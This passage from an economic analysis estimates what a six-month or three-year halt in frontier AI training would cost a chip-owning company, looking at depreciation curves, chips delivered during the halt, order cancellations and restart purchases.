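Faster obsolescence makes a long halt more expensive but reduces its cost relative to that of a short one. If rents fell at a rate of 50% a year, a three-year halt would cost 83% of the chip's value, 3.2 times as much as a six-month halt. If they fell at 8% a year, it would cost 42%, or 4.8 times as much as a six-month halt. The three-year halt is six times as long, so in both cases the cost rises less than proportionally with length.

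The ceiling applies only to the chips. Buildings lose value slowly, so the cost of leaving one empty grows almost in proportion to how long it stays empty. By Epoch AI's figures, a site housing $10 billion of hardware costs about $0.6 billion a year.

### If chips lose most of their value late

The formula assumes that chips lose the same percentage of their value every year. US statisticians make a similar assumption about software, and Zhang and colleagues note that its official lives of three to five years imply depreciation of 33% to 55% a year. A constant rate is a convention, though, and chips may not follow it. In the resale curve that Cao and colleagues fitted for the A100, the chip's value barely falls for three years and then drops steeply.

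A more general formula works for a curve of any shape. If V₀ is the chip's value at the start of the halt, V_T is its value after T years and r is the return on money, the loss is

V₀ − V_T·e^(−rT)

This holds as long as a chip's price reflects the rents it will earn, because those rents must cover both the fall in its value and the return on the money invested in it. The table shows how much each year of a halt would add to the loss if the chips were new when the halt began.

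| Year of the halt | Constant percentage decline | A100 resale curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 13% |
| 4 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 7% | 24% |

On the A100 curve, the fifth year costs two and a half times as much as the first, so a long halt would be disproportionately expensive. The pattern is weaker for chips that are already three years old when the halt begins, which would lose 28% of their value in the first year, 35% in the second and 27% in the third.

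The early part of the curve can't be right, however. It implies that a $12,000 A100 earns only about $1,150 in its first year. At Amazon's launch price of $4.10 an hour, the chip would have earned that much, after running costs, in about 300 hours. Some of that rent paid for the server and network, but far too little to explain the difference. The curve is unreliable there because Cao and colleagues have no resale prices from those years.

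The steep later part is better supported by evidence, but that steepness doesn't show that later months cost more. Suppose a chip earns a steady $8,000 a year for six years and then stops working. It loses 13% of its value in its first year and 48% of its remaining value in its fifth, but leaving it idle costs $8,000 in either year. Any machine with a limited life tends to lose a growing percentage of its remaining value each year. Later months cost more in today's money only if rents rise by more than the 10% a year that the owner could earn elsewhere.

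A steep early decline fits H100 rents well for the chip's first two years. But SemiAnalysis found that contract prices rebounded by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, so an owner whose H100s stood idle would have lost 38% more rent per hour at the end of that period than at the start.

A halt during a lasting shortage could therefore cost as much in its third year as in its first, or more, but this would be because old chips were holding their value, not because they were rapidly becoming obsolete.

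### Chips that arrive during the halt

Chips on order may keep arriving after training stops. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. It expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It also expects growth of about 70% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, according to S&P Global (2026). That would bring its sales for the year to about $720 billion.

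Suppose a company receives chips worth D each year, at a steady pace, and they all stand idle until the halt ends. A chip that arrives after s years is idle for the remaining T − s years. With d as the rate at which rents fall, the deliveries add a loss of

∫₀^T D·e^(−rs)(1 − e^(−k(T−s))) ds = D[(1 − e^(−rT))/r − (e^(−rT) − e^(−kT))/d]

Doubling the length of a short halt nearly quadruples this loss, because twice as many chips stand idle for twice as long on average. The total loss can exceed the value of the original fleet because the company keeps adding chips.

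A fast-growing company's chip deliveries are large compared with what it already owns. If its purchases have doubled every year and its chips lose value at a rate of 30% a year, its whole fleet is worth about as much as one year of purchases at the current pace, because its older purchases were smaller and have lost more of their value. Such a company with $10 billion of chips would be receiving about another $10 billion a year.

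### Would waiting make computing cheaper?

A company that can delay its orders avoids paying for idle chips. But apart from the interest on its money, it saves only if the same computing costs less later. If a company delays a $10 billion purchase for a year and the price of that computing falls at the 30% rate, it pays $7.4 billion, or $6.7 billion in today's money. If the price rises by 17% instead, it pays $11.7 billion, or $10.6 billion in today's money, which is $0.6 billion more than it would have paid without the delay.

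Owned chips lose value largely because new computing gets cheaper, and that same price drop makes it worthwhile to delay purchases. An estimate of a pause's cost that assumes rapid obsolescence for the existing fleet should therefore also count the savings on chips the company hasn't bought yet.

These savings may be smaller than the speed of new chips suggests, because chip prices have risen almost as fast as chip speeds. SemiAnalysis reports a larger gain, with Blackwell chips running frontier models producing 30 times as many tokens per second as Hopper chips did a year earlier. But that gain includes a year of software improvements, some of which would also speed up old chips.

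Hardware also became more expensive in 2026. In the same analysis, SemiAnalysis estimates that memory prices rose sixfold over a year. Microsoft told investors in April that higher prices for memory and other parts accounted for about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026).

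The next generation, Vera Rubin, needs much more memory. Narahari cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that the memory in a Vera Rubin rack will cost about $2.0 million, compared with $374,000 in a current GB300 rack. The extra memory cost accounts for more than 40% of the increase in the rack's price, which nearly doubles. A Vera Rubin rack therefore has to do almost twice the work of a GB300 rack before its computing is any cheaper.

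The memory shortage probably won't last through a three-year halt. The research firm TrendForce expects server memory prices to keep rising through the second half of 2027, though more slowly, Narahari reports. Nvidia expects memory supply to stay tight through its 2028 fiscal year, which ends in January 2028, according to CIO Dive. A company that put off a December 2026 purchase would probably pay more for the same computing in June 2027 but less in December 2029. A joint halt could bring prices down sooner, because AI buyers caused much of the shortage.

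### How far can buyers cancel?

Microsoft claims to have a lot of room to delay spending. In July 2026 an analyst asked its finance chief, Amy Hood, how the company would protect itself if the industry had built too much. She replied that processors have relatively short lead times, so if demand changes, "you just slow down" buying them. She said Microsoft can also stagger the construction and fitting-out of its data centers.

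Microsoft's capital spending in the following quarter was $45.2 billion, and about three-quarters of it went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Perhaps $34 billion a quarter could therefore be delayed. However, Hood had a reason to reassure investors, and she gave no figure for the orders that Microsoft could cancel without penalty.

Meta has committed more of its future spending. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) lists $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contractual commitments as of March 31, 2026. A later BTW Media report puts the total at $349.31 billion. Most of this is for computing capacity from other companies and for servers, networks and data centers. Because the total includes buildings and consumer hardware as well as chips, it doesn't show how many accelerators would arrive during a halt.

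When a customer cancels, its suppliers bear part of the loss. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. They reached $390 billion a quarter later, secwatch.observer reports. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion is due by January 2027 and nearly all the rest by January 2029. Nvidia warns investors that it could be left with excess inventory and purchase obligations if demand falls short, according to Hudson Labs.

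Nvidia could probably resell some of the ordinary memory, since high memory prices have held back sales of consumer PCs. The stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator has fewer other uses. A company would therefore save more by cancelling than the economy as a whole would.

Cancelling chip orders would be easier for a company that halted alone, because other customers would take the chips. Large cloud companies had claimed most of Nvidia's Blackwell output through 2026 and into 2027, according to a market analysis that Narahari cites, and Amazon has since agreed to deploy another two million Nvidia GPUs, CIO Dive reports. With demand this high, the company might have to wait a long time for new chips when it resumed training.

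### The bill for restarting

A developer that has waited three years will probably want new chips before it trains another frontier model. Those chips could cost a great deal, but most of that cost would not be due to the halt.

If the company with $10 billion of chips and $10 billion of yearly deliveries cancels three years of deliveries, it avoids spending $30 billion. When the halt ends, it could buy enough computing to catch up with where those deliveries would have left it. If the price of computing has fallen at the 30% rate, catching up costs $19.8 billion, about a third less than the company would have spent without the halt. If the price hasn't fallen, catching up costs the full $30 billion, and the company saves only the interest.

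Data center owners expect to replace their chips several times even without a halt. Nvidia is backing a site in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years, and each generation of hardware there could involve about 1.5 million GPUs at a total cost of $150 billion to $200 billion. Nvidia expects several such upgrades there. A halt might delay one of them or lead OpenAI to skip a generation, but it wouldn't create the need for new chips, and standing idle wouldn't make the old ones need replacing any sooner.

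Some restart costs do come from the halt. Owners would have to test the chips and replace those that failed to start. Cao and colleagues installed 10% more second-hand chips than they needed, in case some failed. After three years, our company's original chips would be worth about $4.1 billion, so a 10% reserve would cost about $0.4 billion. That figure is probably too high for chips whose history the owner knows.

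If a joint halt ended everywhere on the same day, many companies would order chips at once from suppliers that might have cut production during it, which could raise prices. A 17% premium, equal to the increase The Information reported for early 2027, would add $3.4 billion to the $19.8 billion purchase. Governments could reduce the rush by announcing the end date well ahead or by letting companies take delivery of new chips before training resumed.

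### Six months and three years compared

The table compares a six-month halt with a 36-month one for the same company, using a k of 0.4 and excluding restart costs. Losses are in today's money. If they grew in proportion to time, they would be six times as high for the longer halt.

| Deliveries during the halt | 6 months | 36 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 billion | $7.0 billion | 3.9 |
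| For the first year only | $2.3 billion | $13.0 billion | 5.7 |
| Throughout | $2.3 billion | $18.3 billion | 8.0 |

Without deliveries, the average cost falls from $0.30 billion a month in the short halt to $0.19 billion in the long one. If deliveries continue throughout, it rises from $0.38 billion to $0.51 billion, and the three-year loss is almost twice what the original fleet was worth.

The middle row is probably the most realistic for a halt that everyone expects to be long. A company can't cancel all its orders at once, but it would be unlikely to keep accepting $10 billion of useless chips a year for three years if it could avoid it. With one year of deliveries, the cost grows almost in proportion to the length of the halt.

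Cancelling every delivery saves the company $11.3 billion over the three years, the difference between the top and bottom rows. The saving is the same if the company catches up afterward, because the $19.8 billion catch-up purchase has a present value of $14.7 billion, compared with $25.9 billion for the $30 billion of cancelled deliveries. Adding the catch-up purchase to the losses in the top row would therefore badly overstate the cost of the halt.

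The rate of obsolescence affects the total costs more than the ratio between the long halt's cost and the short one's. If rents fell 8% a year and deliveries continued throughout, the short halt would cost $1.1 billion and the long one $10.3 billion, or 9.6 times as much. At 50% a year, the costs would be $3.3 billion and $22.8 billion, a ratio of 7.0.

Permitted work would reduce all of these losses. If the company's chips were H100s and it could rent them out for 20% less than before, it would lose about 23% of its income after running costs. The 36-month halt would then cost about $1.6 billion without deliveries and $4.3 billion with them.
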